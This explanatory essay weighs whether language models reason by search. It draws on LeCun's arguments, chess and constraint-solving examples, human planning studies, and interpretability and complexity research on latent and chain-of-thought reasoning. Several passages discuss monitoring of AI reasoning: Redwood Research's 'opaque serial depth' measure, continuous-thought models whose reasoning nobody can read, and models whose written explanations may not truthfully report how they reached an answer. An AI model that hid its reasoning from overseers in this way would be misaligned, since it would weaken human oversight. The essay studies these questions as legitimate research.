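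LeCun's best-known argument that language models don't do any of this is that they spend a constant amount of computation on each token. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said this shows that their reasoning is very primitive. Suppose a user asks whether a number is prime and wants only "yes" or "no". The model has the same number of layers to work with whether the number is 7 or has 400 digits. A system that searches can keep going until it finds a factor or runs out of time.

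This shows that a forward pass cannot contain a search of unlimited length. It doesn't rule out a short search within the pass, and the limit applies to each token rather than to the whole answer. A model that generates 10,000 tokens of working before answering "yes" runs about 10,000 passes. LeCun can reply that the extra computation only goes into extending a single line of text, but that is a separate claim, which the fixed amount of computation per token doesn't support.

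In talks from 2023 onwards, LeCun added an argument about errors. Suppose that each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, and that the model can never get back. If the errors are independent, the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is

(1 − e)ⁿ.

If e is one in a thousand, a 1,000-token answer would be correct 37% of the time, and a 10,000-token answer would be correct about once in 22,000 attempts. The arithmetic is right, but the assumptions are doubtful for a model that can notice and correct its mistakes. The formula predicts that longer answers should be much worse, yet R1-Zero's responses grew longer during training as its scores rose.

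LeCun's 2022 paper also contains a concession that matters for premise 2. A machine can use the plans it found slowly in Mode 2 to train its fast policy in Mode 1, much as a learner driver eventually stops having to think about every junction. The machine would then produce the same actions without searching. If reasoning requires search, the machine would have stopped reasoning, even though it would act as well as before.

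Both sides have money at stake. Graepel is reportedly raising a large round of venture capital for Metis, and LeCun has founded a company to develop world models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell access to language models.

### Duvenaud's reply

David Duvenaud, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Toronto, objected that people fail Graepel's three tests as well. Nobody can look inside Duvenaud's head and read his current hypotheses, his brain doesn't keep his knowledge separate from his use of it, and he sometimes makes up explanations afterwards. He asked whether he counts as able to reason by this standard.

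Psychologists have good evidence for the part about explanations. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which they asked shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Forty percent chose the pair on the far right and only 12 percent the pair on the far left. None mentioned the pair's position when giving their reasons, and when the researchers asked about it, almost all denied that it could have mattered.

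Graepel answered that Duvenaud does not reason well on his own either, but that he reasons much better with pencil and paper, and excellently if he also follows the scientific method strictly. In Graepel's view, the process needs structure because nobody escapes their cognitive biases by following a stream of consciousness. Duvenaud replied that we could then apparently get real reasoning, by Graepel's own definition, by giving language models similar tools. He wondered whether Graepel was planning to do this.

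The system that Graepel describes is to a large extent an external addition to existing language models, which it combines with an explicit record and a judge. 机器之心 reports that Daniel Grant, another participant in the discussion, raised the same point by asking whether Graepel meant to build a model that reasons better internally or just to add an external system to existing models. Graepel had not replied when the article appeared.

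He also concedes more than he seems to in his answer about pencil and paper. If people reason badly without paper and better with it, then they do reason without it. An explicit record would then make reasoning more reliable without being necessary for it, and the same may be true of search. That position is reasonable, and important for medicine or engineering, but it does not support an essay titled *LLMs Don't Reason*. A model that writes a chain of thought already has a kind of paper, which weakens the reply that paper adds something language models lack altogether. Another participant in the same discussion argued that paper mainly extends working memory and cannot create an ability to reason where there was none.

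Graepel responded similarly to a critic who thought the question was pointless because language models already do so many things well. He asked whether the models were reliable in areas where nobody can check the answers, whether they had produced strong new scientific theories, and whether the critic would let one decide on his medical treatment. The critic said not yet, but blamed current reinforcement learning methods rather than the design of the models. These questions are useful for deciding whether to trust a system, but a human doctor could reason about every patient without being reliable where nobody can check the answers or having produced a strong new scientific theory.

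### Reasoning without alternatives

Premise 1 fits some kinds of reasoning better than others. It fits a Go player, who has to choose one move from many. It also fits someone who has lost their keys, thinks they must be in the coat or the bag, finds the coat empty, and concludes they are in the bag. It doesn't obviously fit someone who knows the museum closes on Tuesdays, remembers that today is Tuesday, and concludes that the museum is closed, because that person, like the student who follows somebody else's proof, has nothing to choose.

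In *Metacognition of Inferential Transitions*, Shea starts from the requirement that the thinker must have some appreciation that the conclusion follows, which is close to Boghossian's taking condition. Shea argues that this appreciation can be an epistemic feeling, such as the sense that a step is right or that something is off, rather than a further belief about the inference.

On Shea's account, the museum visitor reasons if the conclusion feels to them like it follows, whether or not they compare it with anything. Reasoners search when they need to, because feeling doubt gives them a reason to look for another way. A defender of premise 1 could reply that inferences like the museum one are too trivial to matter, and that the argument is about hard problems. That is fair, but the conclusion should then be that language models cannot reason about hard problems, which is easier to test.

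### Chess with very little search

*Reasoning is not search*, a post on the internet forum LessWrong, uses a chess game to argue against premise 2. Chess ought to be the best case for the premise, because even human players look ahead. In the game, the post's author had less material than the opponent, an exposed king and little time left. Moving one of their rooks would open their bishop's line towards the white king, but most rook moves would let White check with the queen and then block the attack with a bishop.

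Only three rook moves avoided this. One of them still let White give up the queen for a rook and a bishop, so the author moved the rook to a square where White could take it for nothing, and White took it. The author gives no reason for passing over the third move. A few moves later, the author needed a check that White could not block. White's queen was guarding the square where a block was possible. Only one rook move cut the queen off from that square, and checkmate followed.

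The author was struck by how little tree search this involved. Most of the thinking went into finding constraints on the next move, and then a move that satisfied them. The constraints could also come from outside the board, such as the time left. The author thinks much human reasoning works this way, because a tightly enough constrained problem leaves nothing to search.

A commenter objected that chess programs also avoid most of the tree. The standard method, alpha–beta pruning, stops examining a move as soon as one reply shows that it is worse than a move the program has already found. The saving can be enormous. With 35 legal moves in each position and six half-moves of looking ahead, there are 35⁶ lines of play, or about 1.8 billion. If the program always happens to examine the best move first, pruning cuts this to

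35³ + 35³ − 1 = 85,749.

The author replied that programs still search orders of magnitude more than people do, because people use structure that is specific to the problem and sometimes new to them. The move counts support this, since the post mentions perhaps a dozen possible moves and replies, while even a perfectly ordered search six half-moves deep would examine tens of thousands.

But this is still a search, though a small and well-directed one. The author considered several rook moves, rejected some because of how White would reply, and picked one of the rest. The post shows that reasoning need not look like AlphaGo's search, which is roughly what its author set out to show. It doesn't show that people can play a combination like this without any search. The author may also have searched more than they noticed, since people's reports of their own thinking are often incomplete.

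### Solving by constraints

The post's broader point about constraints has a precise form in computer science. A constraint satisfaction problem consists of variables, a set of possible values for each, and rules about which values can go together. Suppose meetings A, B and C each need one of three time slots, with A before B and B before C. Trying every combination would mean checking 27 timetables.

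Constraint propagation instead removes values that cannot work. A can't be in slot 3, because that would leave no later slot for B, and B can't be in slot 1, because that would leave no earlier slot for A. For the same reasons, B can't be in slot 3 and C can't be in slot 1. Only slot 2 is left for B, so A must be in slot 1 and C in slot 3. This solves the problem without guessing, and people solve easy sudokus the same way.

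*Reasoning is not search* quotes the textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who write that algorithms for constraint problems can often handle problems "orders of magnitude larger" than general-purpose search algorithms can. This is true, but most of these algorithms also search, because propagation alone can fail to settle a problem. Suppose three meetings, A, B and C, must fit into two slots, and no two can share a slot. This is impossible, but checking the meetings two at a time rules out nothing, because any two of them fit. A program has to try putting A in slot 1, find that B and C would then both need slot 2, and then try A in slot 2, which fails in the same way. Practical solvers alternate between propagating constraints and trying a value, and they backtrack when a value fails.

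So inference alone can solve some problems that look as if they need search, and it makes the search much shorter for many others. The timetable is a counterexample to the claim that reasoning always requires exploring a tree. A defender of premise 2 could say that ruling out slot 3 for A is already a tiny search, since it considers a possibility and rejects it because of its consequences. On that reading, almost any elimination counts as search.

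### How far ahead people look

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot did the classic study of how chess players think, first published in 1946 and later translated as *Thought and Choice in Chess*. He showed players an unfamiliar position and asked them to think aloud while they chose a move. Some were grandmasters, including the world champions Alexander Alekhine and Max Euwe, and others were strong amateurs. The grandmasters chose better moves, but they did not look much further ahead than the amateurs or consider many more possibilities. Both groups considered roughly thirty moves and looked at most about seven half-moves ahead.

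De Groot concluded that the grandmasters' advantage lay mainly in what they saw when they first looked at a position. After he showed players a position for a few seconds, the grandmasters could put nearly all the pieces back in the right places from memory, and weaker players could not. In 1996 Fernand Gobet and Herbert Simon found similar evidence in Kasparov's simultaneous matches against teams of strong players. He still played at grandmaster level, even though he had far less time for each move than in a tournament.

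These results count against the idea that better reasoning is simply more search. But everyone in de Groot's study searched, including the grandmasters. Players often returned to the same move several times and followed it further each time, which de Groot called progressive deepening. His sample was also small, and chess is so complicated that it is hard to tell from a player's words how far ahead they looked.

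Bas van Opheusden and colleagues tried to measure this more exactly with a simpler game in *Expertise Increases Planning Depth in Human Gameplay* (2023). Two players take turns placing pieces on a board of 4 rows by 9 columns, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game is easy to learn but has around 10¹⁶ possible positions, too many to memorise. The researchers wrote a heuristic search program that scores positions by simple features such as three pieces in a row, extends the most promising line of play first, drops lines that look bad and sometimes overlooks a feature, as people do. They then adjusted the program's settings to match each player's choices as closely as possible, which gave them an estimate of how far ahead that player was planning.

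Players planned further ahead as they gained experience. The researchers found this both in the laboratory and in data from more than a million people who played the game on a phone app. The program was only a model of what the players were doing, and another model might give different depths. But its settings also helped to predict how long players took to move and where they looked on the board, data the researchers had not used to fit the program. That makes it more likely that the players really were searching.

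De Groot's findings and van Opheusden's are compatible. Skilled players see more at a glance, and in at least some games they also look further ahead. The studies are good evidence that search improves human decisions. They can't show that search is necessary for reasoning, because neither included a group that reasoned without it. Both are also limited to games, where the whole task is choosing between alternatives.

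### What premise 2 asks of premise 3

The argument works only if "search" means the same thing in premises 2 and 3. If it means building an explicit tree, as AlphaGo did, premise 3 seems true, because a language model that writes one line of text builds no such tree. But premise 2 is then false, because the person planning three meetings reasons without a tree, and the chess player with a dozen moves in mind more or less does too.

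Now suppose "search" means considering alternatives and dropping some because of where they lead, no matter how few there are or where this happens. Premise 2 is then far more plausible, at least for hard problems, but premise 3 is much harder to defend. A model appears to search in this sense when it writes out an opening for the 24 puzzle, notes that it fails and starts again from another one. The network may also compare alternatives within a forward pass, before it has written anything.

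## Computation inside the network, before any step is written

A language model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas can answer "Austin" without writing "Texas" first. It may have learned a direct link from Dallas to Austin in training, or it may work out Texas inside the forward pass. If one unwritten step can fit into a pass, then several might fit, and the network might also consider two alternatives and drop one. Premise 3, that a language model generating text does not search, could then be false even for a model that answers in one word.

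### How much fits into one pass

In each layer of the network, a mechanism called attention moves information between positions in the text, and a second component processes the information at each position. The layers run in order. If each step of a problem depends on the result of the previous step and takes at least one layer, a network with 48 layers can do at most 48 steps before it has to produce a token.

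A fixed number of layers rules out searches that need many steps in sequence, but not searches that try many short sequences in parallel. The 24 puzzle has 3,888 sequences, but each is only three operations long, so a wide enough network could work through all of them at once in a few layers. This doesn't mean that any language model does so.

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal made the limit precise for transformers, the type of network behind nearly all large language models. They proved that if the numbers inside a transformer have realistically limited precision, circuits in a class called TC⁰ can compute anything the transformer computes in one pass. These circuits consist of threshold gates, each of which outputs 1 if enough of its inputs are 1. A longer input may need more gates, but the number of layers stays the same. These circuits are still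 powerful enough to multiply and sort numbers.

Most complexity theorists believe that TC⁰ leaves out some problems with long chains of dependent steps, such as working out where each of five cups ends up after repeated shuffling. If TC⁰ is smaller than a class called NC¹, as they believe, no network with a fixed number of layers can solve the cup problem for every number of shuffles. As of August 2026, nobody had proved that the two classes differ.

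The theorem concerns inputs that grow without limit, so it implies little about any particular question. A network could combine the shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes only 10 rounds for 1,024 shuffles. Even if each round took four layers, the network would need only 40, so 48 layers would be enough.

Writing a step down gets around the limit, because the next pass starts at the first layer with the result in its input. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* discusses a measure that Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2026. The measure is the length of the longest path through a computation that doesn't pass through anything a person could read, such as a written token. For an ordinary language model, that path is about one forward pass long, however much the model writes.

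### Dallas, Texas, Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for the Texas step inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by the company. Single neurons are hard to interpret because most of them respond to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a replacement model that imitates part of the network using 30 million "features", many of which match something recognisable, such as Texas or a tendency to name a capital. They then traced which features influenced which others. Dallas features activated Texas features, which combined with the features for capitals to favour "Austin". The Dallas features also favoured "Austin" directly, so the model used both routes.

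A diagram of the replacement model is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, the researchers intervened on Claude itself as it processed the prompt. They suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. Claude then answered "Sacramento". A stored link from Dallas to Austin could not have produced that answer, so for this prompt at least, Claude works through an intermediate step.

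This is an inference, but it isn't a search, because only one state contains Dallas and the model has no alternatives to choose between. The group's study of rhyme comes closer to search. They gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude had started the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Claude wrote a different line that led up to "habit". They also injected "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in a random sample of 25 poems, and the new line ended in the injected word 70% of the time.

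So the model generated two candidates, chose one and wrote towards it. These are parts of search as defined so far, but nothing in the experiment shows the steps in between, in which the model would follow each candidate to see what sort of line would result. "Rabbit" may simply have been the stronger association after a line about a carrot.

It is also unclear how often this happens. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half the poems they looked at. Their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are ones where it worked.

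### Looking ahead in chess

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Erik Jenner and colleagues reported more direct evidence of looking ahead in a chess network. They studied the network from Leela Chess Zero, a program that normally combines it with a tree search. They removed the search, so the network picked each move in one forward pass. The network is a transformer that treats the 64 squares much as a language model treats tokens. They used about 22,000 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not, so the right move was not obvious.

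One of their methods was to train a probe, a small separate program that predicts something from a network's internal state. In positions where Leela rated one line of play clearly best, a probe could predict the player's second move, the one after the opponent's reply, with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe did far worse on a network with random parameters, which suggests that the probe did not compute the moves itself.

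But information can be present in a network without affecting what the network does, so Jenner and colleagues also intervened on the network's internal state. Suppose the best line is a knight sacrifice, a forced capture and then checkmate by a rook. They altered the board slightly so that this line no longer worked, ran the network on the altered board, and copied the internal state for a single square into a run on the original board. For most squares this made little difference, but copying the state for the square where the rook would later land often lowered the probability the network gave to the knight move. Intervention is stronger evidence than probing because it shows that the network used the information to choose its move.

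These puzzles mostly have one forced line, so the network could solve them by following that line without comparing it with others. In 2025 Diogo Cruz extended the work and found that the same network sometimes uses information about positions up to seven moves ahead, and that it considers more than one sequence of moves. How far ahead it looked varied widely with the position.

This comes close to search within a single forward pass, but Leela's network was trained only on chess. It learned by predicting the moves a tree search would choose, which rewards looking ahead far more directly than predicting web pages does. The result shows that a transformer can learn to look ahead, but it doesn't show whether language models have learned to.

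### A small graph

Graphs make it easier to see exactly what a network has learned. In a graph with the arrows A→B, A→C, B→D, B→E, C→F, C→G, F→H and F→I, the task might be to get from A to H. Someone who starts at A has to choose between B and C, and nothing nearby shows which is right. Starting from H is much easier, because only F leads to H, only C leads to F, and only A leads to C.

Jannik Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer transformer on problems like this, using trees with 16 points, and it solved 99.7% of new ones. When they examined the network, they found that it worked backwards from the goal, one arrow per layer. Six layers are too few to trace the longest paths this way, so the network also worked out pieces of the path at other positions in the text and then joined them. The researchers confirmed this partly by intervening in the network's computation.

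The network learned to work backwards through the tree, which is multi-step reasoning without a written step. This method avoids search because only one arrow leads to each point, so there are no alternatives to compare.

Abulhair Saparov and colleagues used graphs in which a point can have several arrows leading to it, so that working backwards also involves choices. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024), they report that small transformers can learn to solve these, and that they do it by a neat method. For every point, the network keeps a set of the points it can reach. Each layer then merges these sets. In the example above, the sets for A, B and C would grow like this:

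| Point | At the start | After one merge | After two merges |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C | B, C, D, E, F, G | B, C, D, E, F, G, H, I |
| B | D, E | D, E | D, E |
| C | F, G | F, G, H, I | F, G, H, I |

H is in C's set but not in B's, so the first step should be to C. The reach doubles with each merge, so ten merges would cover paths of up to 1,024 steps. This is a search by almost any definition, because the network follows every alternative and picks one by where it leads before it writes anything.

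As the graphs got bigger, the method became harder for the networks to learn, and adding parameters did not help. The paper's title refers to this result. The choice of training examples also mattered, because graphs drawn at random seldom require looking many steps ahead, and networks trained on them learned shortcuts that failed on deeper problems. Saparov and colleagues concluded that making models larger will probably not make them search reliably. That is a long extrapolation from small networks trained on one task. But language models train on ordinary text, which is not a carefully balanced set of graph problems, so they may never learn a method that their architecture could carry out.

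Allen-Zhu (2026), in *Physics of Language Models*, found a similar gap in models trained on ordinary web text. In the test, a model is given three people's birth years and told that each of three other people was born in the same year as one of the first three. It must then give the birth year of one of the second three. The problem is about 100 tokens long, and guessing among the three years would be right 33.3% of the time. Allen-Zhu trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, each on at least a trillion tokens. Almost all scored within five percentage points of guessing. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did better, at about 50%, and they lost most of that advantage when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the statements.

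The same models could repeat a directly stated birth year almost perfectly, so they could retrieve the facts. They failed to combine two of them, even though two steps fit easily into 32 layers. Allen-Zhu concludes that what matters is whether a model can learn a computation in training, not whether some setting of its weights could perform it. These were base models, without the later training that commercial models get. Allen-Zhu recommends adding reasoning examples early in training.

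### Two facts and no working

The most common test of unwritten reasoning in larger models is a question that requires two remembered facts, but a model can sometimes answer correctly without combining them. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, use the example of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might answer "the United States" because it has often seen that country mentioned near her name. The researchers therefore removed questions where the person and the answer might have appeared together in training. When the best models knew both facts, they answered the remaining questions correctly about 80% of the time if the unwritten middle step was a country, but only about 5% of the time if it was a year.

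Another way to exclude shortcuts is to invent the facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models including GPT-4o, after extra training on invented facts, could not combine two of them but could sometimes combine one with a real fact. No model could have memorised an answer that depended on an invented fact, so the successes are good evidence of unwritten reasoning. The failures are harder to interpret, because a fact learned in brief extra training may be stored differently from one that appeared in thousands of documents.

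Timing may be part of the explanation. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which a network found the middle answer but its later layers often failed to use it. One of these, by Eden Biran and colleagues (2024), looked at questions such as who was married to the performer of "Imagine". The network first has to identify the performer as John Lennon. If it does this too late, it may already have passed the layers that store who his wife was. The researchers copied the internal state from a later layer into an earlier one, so that the network could use those layers again. This corrected up to 66% of the wrong answers.

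Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, published much more recent measurements in January 2026. A typical question asks which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. The model had to give its answer immediately, and always giving the most common answer would score under 5%. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, found large improvements over older models:

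| Model | Two facts | Three facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

No model did clearly better than chance on questions that needed four facts. The Gemini figures are slightly uncertain because Gemini's hidden reasoning cannot be switched off, so Greenblatt had to use a workaround. He estimated a bit under a 10% chance that this seriously inflated the scores.

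The Claude and Gemini scores in the table come from prompts that put the numbers from 1 to 300 between the question and the answer. Without this filler, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% and 18%. In 2022, writing dots had not helped LaMDA. Filler tokens give the network more positions at which to work in parallel, although they contain no results and add no layers. Recent models seem to have learned to use these extra positions. Repeating the question several times helped about as much as filler.

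Missing knowledge explains very little of the remaining error. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single-fact questions correctly, so if combining facts added no errors, it should have answered about 0.997², or 99.4%, of the two-fact questions correctly. It did worse on the two-fact questions than Opus 4 did. When it could write out its reasoning, it scored 96.8% on the whole set.

Greenblatt also put the facts in the prompt as tables, so Opus 4.5 only had to look things up in one table after another. With the question and tables repeated, it followed two or three links perfectly and four links more than 75% of the time. This suggests that the main difficulty for large models is now retrieving the second fact from the parameters in time, rather than following the chain. It also suggests that Allen-Zhu's near-random scores reflect a limit of those models and their training, not of transformers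 in general.

A question like the one about Tesla has a single path to its answer, so getting it right is not evidence of search. The failures matter more for the dispute, because a network that cannot follow one chain of four facts is unlikely to be comparing several chains of that length, at least when it has to recall the facts itself.

### Thoughts that never become words

An ordinary language model throws away most of what it has computed each time it picks a token. One choice from a vocabulary of 196,608 tokens carries at most 17.6 bits. Later passes can still use the internal states for earlier positions, but a result from the last layer can get back to the first only as a written token.

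In 2024, Shibo Hao and colleagues at Meta removed this restriction in a design called Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". In its thinking mode, the model feeds its final internal state, a long vector of numbers, straight back in as the next input instead of picking a token. The researchers started with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and gradually replaced the written steps in its training examples with these continuous thoughts. On logic puzzles that amount to finding a path through a graph, Coconut scored 97.0%, compared with 77.5% for a version that wrote out its steps. On the school word problems in GSM8K, it did worse, scoring 34.1% against 42.9%.

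*Reasoning by Superposition* (Zhu and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for the good result on graphs, which is that one vector can hold several branches of a search at once. Give each point v in the graph its own vector uᵥ, of length 1 and at right angles to all the others. Let V_c be the set of points that can be reached from the start in at most c steps. After c continuous thoughts, the model in their construction holds

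t_c = (1/√|V_c|) × Σ uᵥ, summed over every v in V_c.

In the graph above, the first thought is a mixture of A, B and C. The second also includes D, E, F and G, and the third adds H and I, which makes nine points. To check whether H is reachable, the model takes the dot product of the third thought, t₃, and H's vector, and gets 1/√9, or 1/3. For a point Z with no path from A, it would get 0. A model that writes out its steps has to choose B or C at the first step, and if it chooses B it will have to backtrack.

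Zhu and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer can solve such problems in this way, using no more thoughts than there are steps in the longest of the shortest paths between points in the graph. The best method known for written chains takes a number of steps that grows with the square of the number of points. Zhu and colleagues also trained small models and found that the models formed these mixtures without being trained to.

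The method needs a separate direction for every point, so bigger graphs need longer vectors. The signal also gets weaker as the mixture grows, and with 900 points it would be 1/30. The search is blind, like the program that tries all 3,888 sequences, because it keeps every branch without estimating which look promising. Nobody can read a continuous thought directly, so each one adds to the opaque serial depth that Redwood Research wants AI companies to report.

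Coconut is evidence against the view that a network of this kind cannot search. It narrowly fails to refute premise 3, because that premise is about a model generating text, and Coconut searches while it is not generating any.

### The claim that reasoning is latent

Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, argues from evidence like this that researchers should look for a model's reasoning first in its internal states and second in its written text. Wang compares three hypotheses: that the reasoning happens in the internal states, that it happens in the written steps, and that only the amount of computation matters, whatever form it takes. Most studies change the internal states, the text and the amount of computation together. Asking a model to write out its steps, for instance, changes all three, so a better score doesn't show which of them helped.

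Wang's experiments try to separate the effects of internal states, written steps and extra computation, using three open models with up to 32 billion parameters and the same compute budget for each method. On school word problems, adjusting the models' internal states scored 1.9 points higher than the next best method. Written steps did best, by 2.3 points, on questions where the answer had to follow a written retrieval plan. On 500 harder mathematics problems, extra computation, such as making several attempts and letting a verifier choose, did best by 3.4 points. No method was clearly best on programming tasks. The best causal evidence also came from the word problems, where models scored 4.9 points higher when Wang damaged the written text and preserved the internal state than when Wang did the reverse.

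These differences are small, and the design favours the pattern that Wang found. Wang sorted the tasks into categories beforehand, and each category's setup gave an advantage to the method expected to win there. For example, the written plan controlled what the model could retrieve, and the harder mathematics problems came with a verifier. Some of the other evidence comes from models like Coconut, which researchers had trained to reason without words, so it reveals little about models without that training. Wang acknowledges that many of these studies did not match the amount of computation, and cites a study in which good and bad continuous thoughts were hard to tell apart, which would make searching among them difficult.

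The claim is also easy to overinterpret. Every token a model writes comes from its internal states, so we should expect changing those states to change the answers. And reasoning in internal states need not be search. On the problems Wang considered the most search-heavy, making more attempts and checking them helped most, which is search outside the forward pass.

### Telling search from recall

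A stored pattern and an internal search can produce the same answer, and the two often mix. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by two routes at once. One estimates the rough size of the answer, and the other uses the stored fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The feature for this fact was also active when the model predicted the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded, gives 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed to 1998. So the model had memorised the sum of two digits and was reusing it in a calculation it had probably never seen set out as a sum. Finding something memorised inside a network therefore doesn't show that the network recalled the whole answer.

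Testing a network on problems that cannot be in its training data, such as freshly generated graphs, rules out recall of the whole answer. The network could still be using a good rule of thumb instead of searching, like the intuition that lets a chess master see a move at once. Varying the number of steps a problem needs helps to distinguish the two. If the network searches layer by layer, problems that need more steps should need more layers, and skipping some layers should cause errors on those problems first. An answer from a rule of thumb should depend much less on how many steps away the goal is.

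The most informative experiment would change how the network assesses the option it did not choose. In the graph, researchers could change the internal state so that H appears in B's set and not in C's. A network that chooses by comparing the two sets should now go to B. If it had recognised C as the answer without examining B, it would have no assessment of B to change. The rhyme experiment did not test this, because the researchers got the model to choose "habit" by suppressing "rabbit". To show a search, they would have to leave both words alone, change only the model's estimate of how good a line each would lead to, and find that the choice changed.

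## A single chain of thought: one path, and whether its steps produce the answer

Writing steps down in a chain of thought lets a model carry out more dependent steps than fit into one forward pass. In the five-cups example, the model can write down where the cups are after the first shuffle, read that line together with the second shuffle, and write down the new order. It can continue this way for a thousand shuffles, and the last will be no harder than the first.

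### What written steps add

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved a general version of this for circuits made of AND, OR and NOT gates. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute anything that a circuit with T gates can if it writes T steps. In the proof, the transformer writes the output of one gate at each step. Attention fetches the next gate's inputs from the question or the text already written, and the rest of the network computes the gate's output.

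Suppose the input is 0 and 1, and the circuit flips the first number and then checks whether both are now 1. The model writes 1, because NOT 0 is 1, and then 1 again, because 1 AND 1 is 1. A real circuit might be thousands of gates deep, but the network can stay shallow because each result it writes goes back in at the first layer.

Li and colleagues also trained small transformers to track shuffles of five objects. Without written steps, the networks mostly scored about 20%, no better than guessing among five positions. With written steps, even shallow networks learned the task. The steps also gave the networks more to learn from, since each training example included all the intermediate orders. But other networks trained to predict the same orders without reading them back did much worse, so most of the benefit came from reading the steps back. This also explains why writing dots did not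 help LaMDA, since a dot takes up a forward pass but carries no result to the next one.

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) showed that how much a chain adds depends on its length relative to n, the number of tokens in the question. If the chain grows only with the logarithm of n, which is about 10 steps for a 1,000-token question, it adds very little, and they found no concrete problem it would help with. If it grows in proportion to n, a transformer can follow any process with a fixed number of states, including the cups. With about n² steps, or a million for the same question, it can work out whether a route exists from one point to another in a graph of one-way arrows. If the length can be any fixed power of n, a transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, the usual theoretical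 standard for a practical algorithm.

The proofs use an idealised form of attention and slightly modified layers. The proofs that a shorter chain is not enough also rely on standard conjectures about complexity. Merrill and Sabharwal note that running a large model for that many passes would often be impractical.

Transformers can simulate any Turing machine if the length of the chain is unlimited, according to the overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026). A Turing machine can run any program, including tree search. Some transformer could therefore carry out AlphaGo's entire search as a single sequence of text, writing down each position and its value and looking back at the list to decide which position to extend. So premise 3 can't rest only on the fact that a language model produces a single sequence. It has to be a claim about what trained models do with that sequence,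 which these theorems don't cover. They show that suitable parameters exist, but training may not find them, as Allen-Zhu's experiments illustrate.

### One line and a bad first step

In the 24 puzzle with 4, 9, 10 and 13, a model that writes one operation per line doesn't have to plan all three operations in one pass, because each line uses the numbers left by the previous lines.

But if it starts with the dead end 4 + 9 = 13, it might go on to write 13 + 13 = 26 and 26 − 10 = 16, and it could reach 24 only by going back. Even after a good first step, 10 − 4 = 6, only one of the 18 possible second steps still leads to 24.

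LeCun's argument about compounding errors generalises this. If each step has a 1% chance of going wrong and every error is fatal, a chain of 100 steps is correct only about 37% of the time. On this view, writing more steps gives a model more computing power but also more chances to make a fatal error.

That figure assumes that errors are independent, but in practice they are likely to cluster on hard problems. Suppose a model never makes a mistake on half its problems and makes a mistake at 2% of steps on the other half. Its average error rate is still 1% per step, but it now gets

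(1 + 0.98¹⁰⁰) / 2 ≈ 57%

of the 100-step problems right.

The assumption that a wrong step is fatal matters much more. Suppose a model on the right track goes wrong at 1% of steps, and a model on the wrong track has a 20% chance at each step of noticing and getting back. In the long run, it will be on the right track

0.20 / (0.20 + 0.01) ≈ 95%

of the time, whether the chain has 100 steps or 10,000. Even if it had only a 5% chance of recovering at each step, the figure would be 83%. The exponential decline disappears as soon as there is any steady chance of recovery. Reasoning models often do write that an earlier step was wrong, so this isn't a far-fetched assumption, though how often they are right about it is an empirical question.

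Errors also differ in how much they change the final answer. *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that works out 7 × 26 by writing 7 × 2 = 14, 10 × 14 = 140, 7 × 6 = 42 and 140 + 42 = 182. If it writes 7 × 2 = 15, it will get 192, because the next step multiplies the error of 1 by 10. If it writes 7 × 6 = 43, it will get 183, which is off by only 1.

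Zhang and colleagues proved that the effect of such errors can stay bounded, grow in proportion to the number of steps, or grow exponentially, depending on how strongly each step magnifies errors from earlier steps. LeCun's formula deals with answers that are either right or wrong, so the two results are not directly comparable, but both depend on what later steps do with earlier mistakes. Zhang and colleagues also proved that if nothing limits the magnification, the final error can be arbitrarily large even when the model answers each individual question nearly correctly.

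They also identify a benefit of chains unrelated to the number of layers. A model may have been trained only on single-digit products, multiplications by ten and additions. Answering 7 × 26 directly is then an unfamiliar type of task, but a chain breaks it into four familiar ones.

Even where errors do compound, this shows only that long chains are unreliable. Someone who multiplies two ten-digit numbers by hand will probably make a mistake, but they are still doing arithmetic.

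### Whether the answer depends on the steps

All of this assumes that the model gets its answer from the steps it writes. People often confuse three questions: whether the model needs the text to reach its answer, whether the text truthfully reports how it got there, and whether the process is reasoning. Graepel's complaint that models make up their explanations is about truthfulness, but he uses it to argue that they don't reason.

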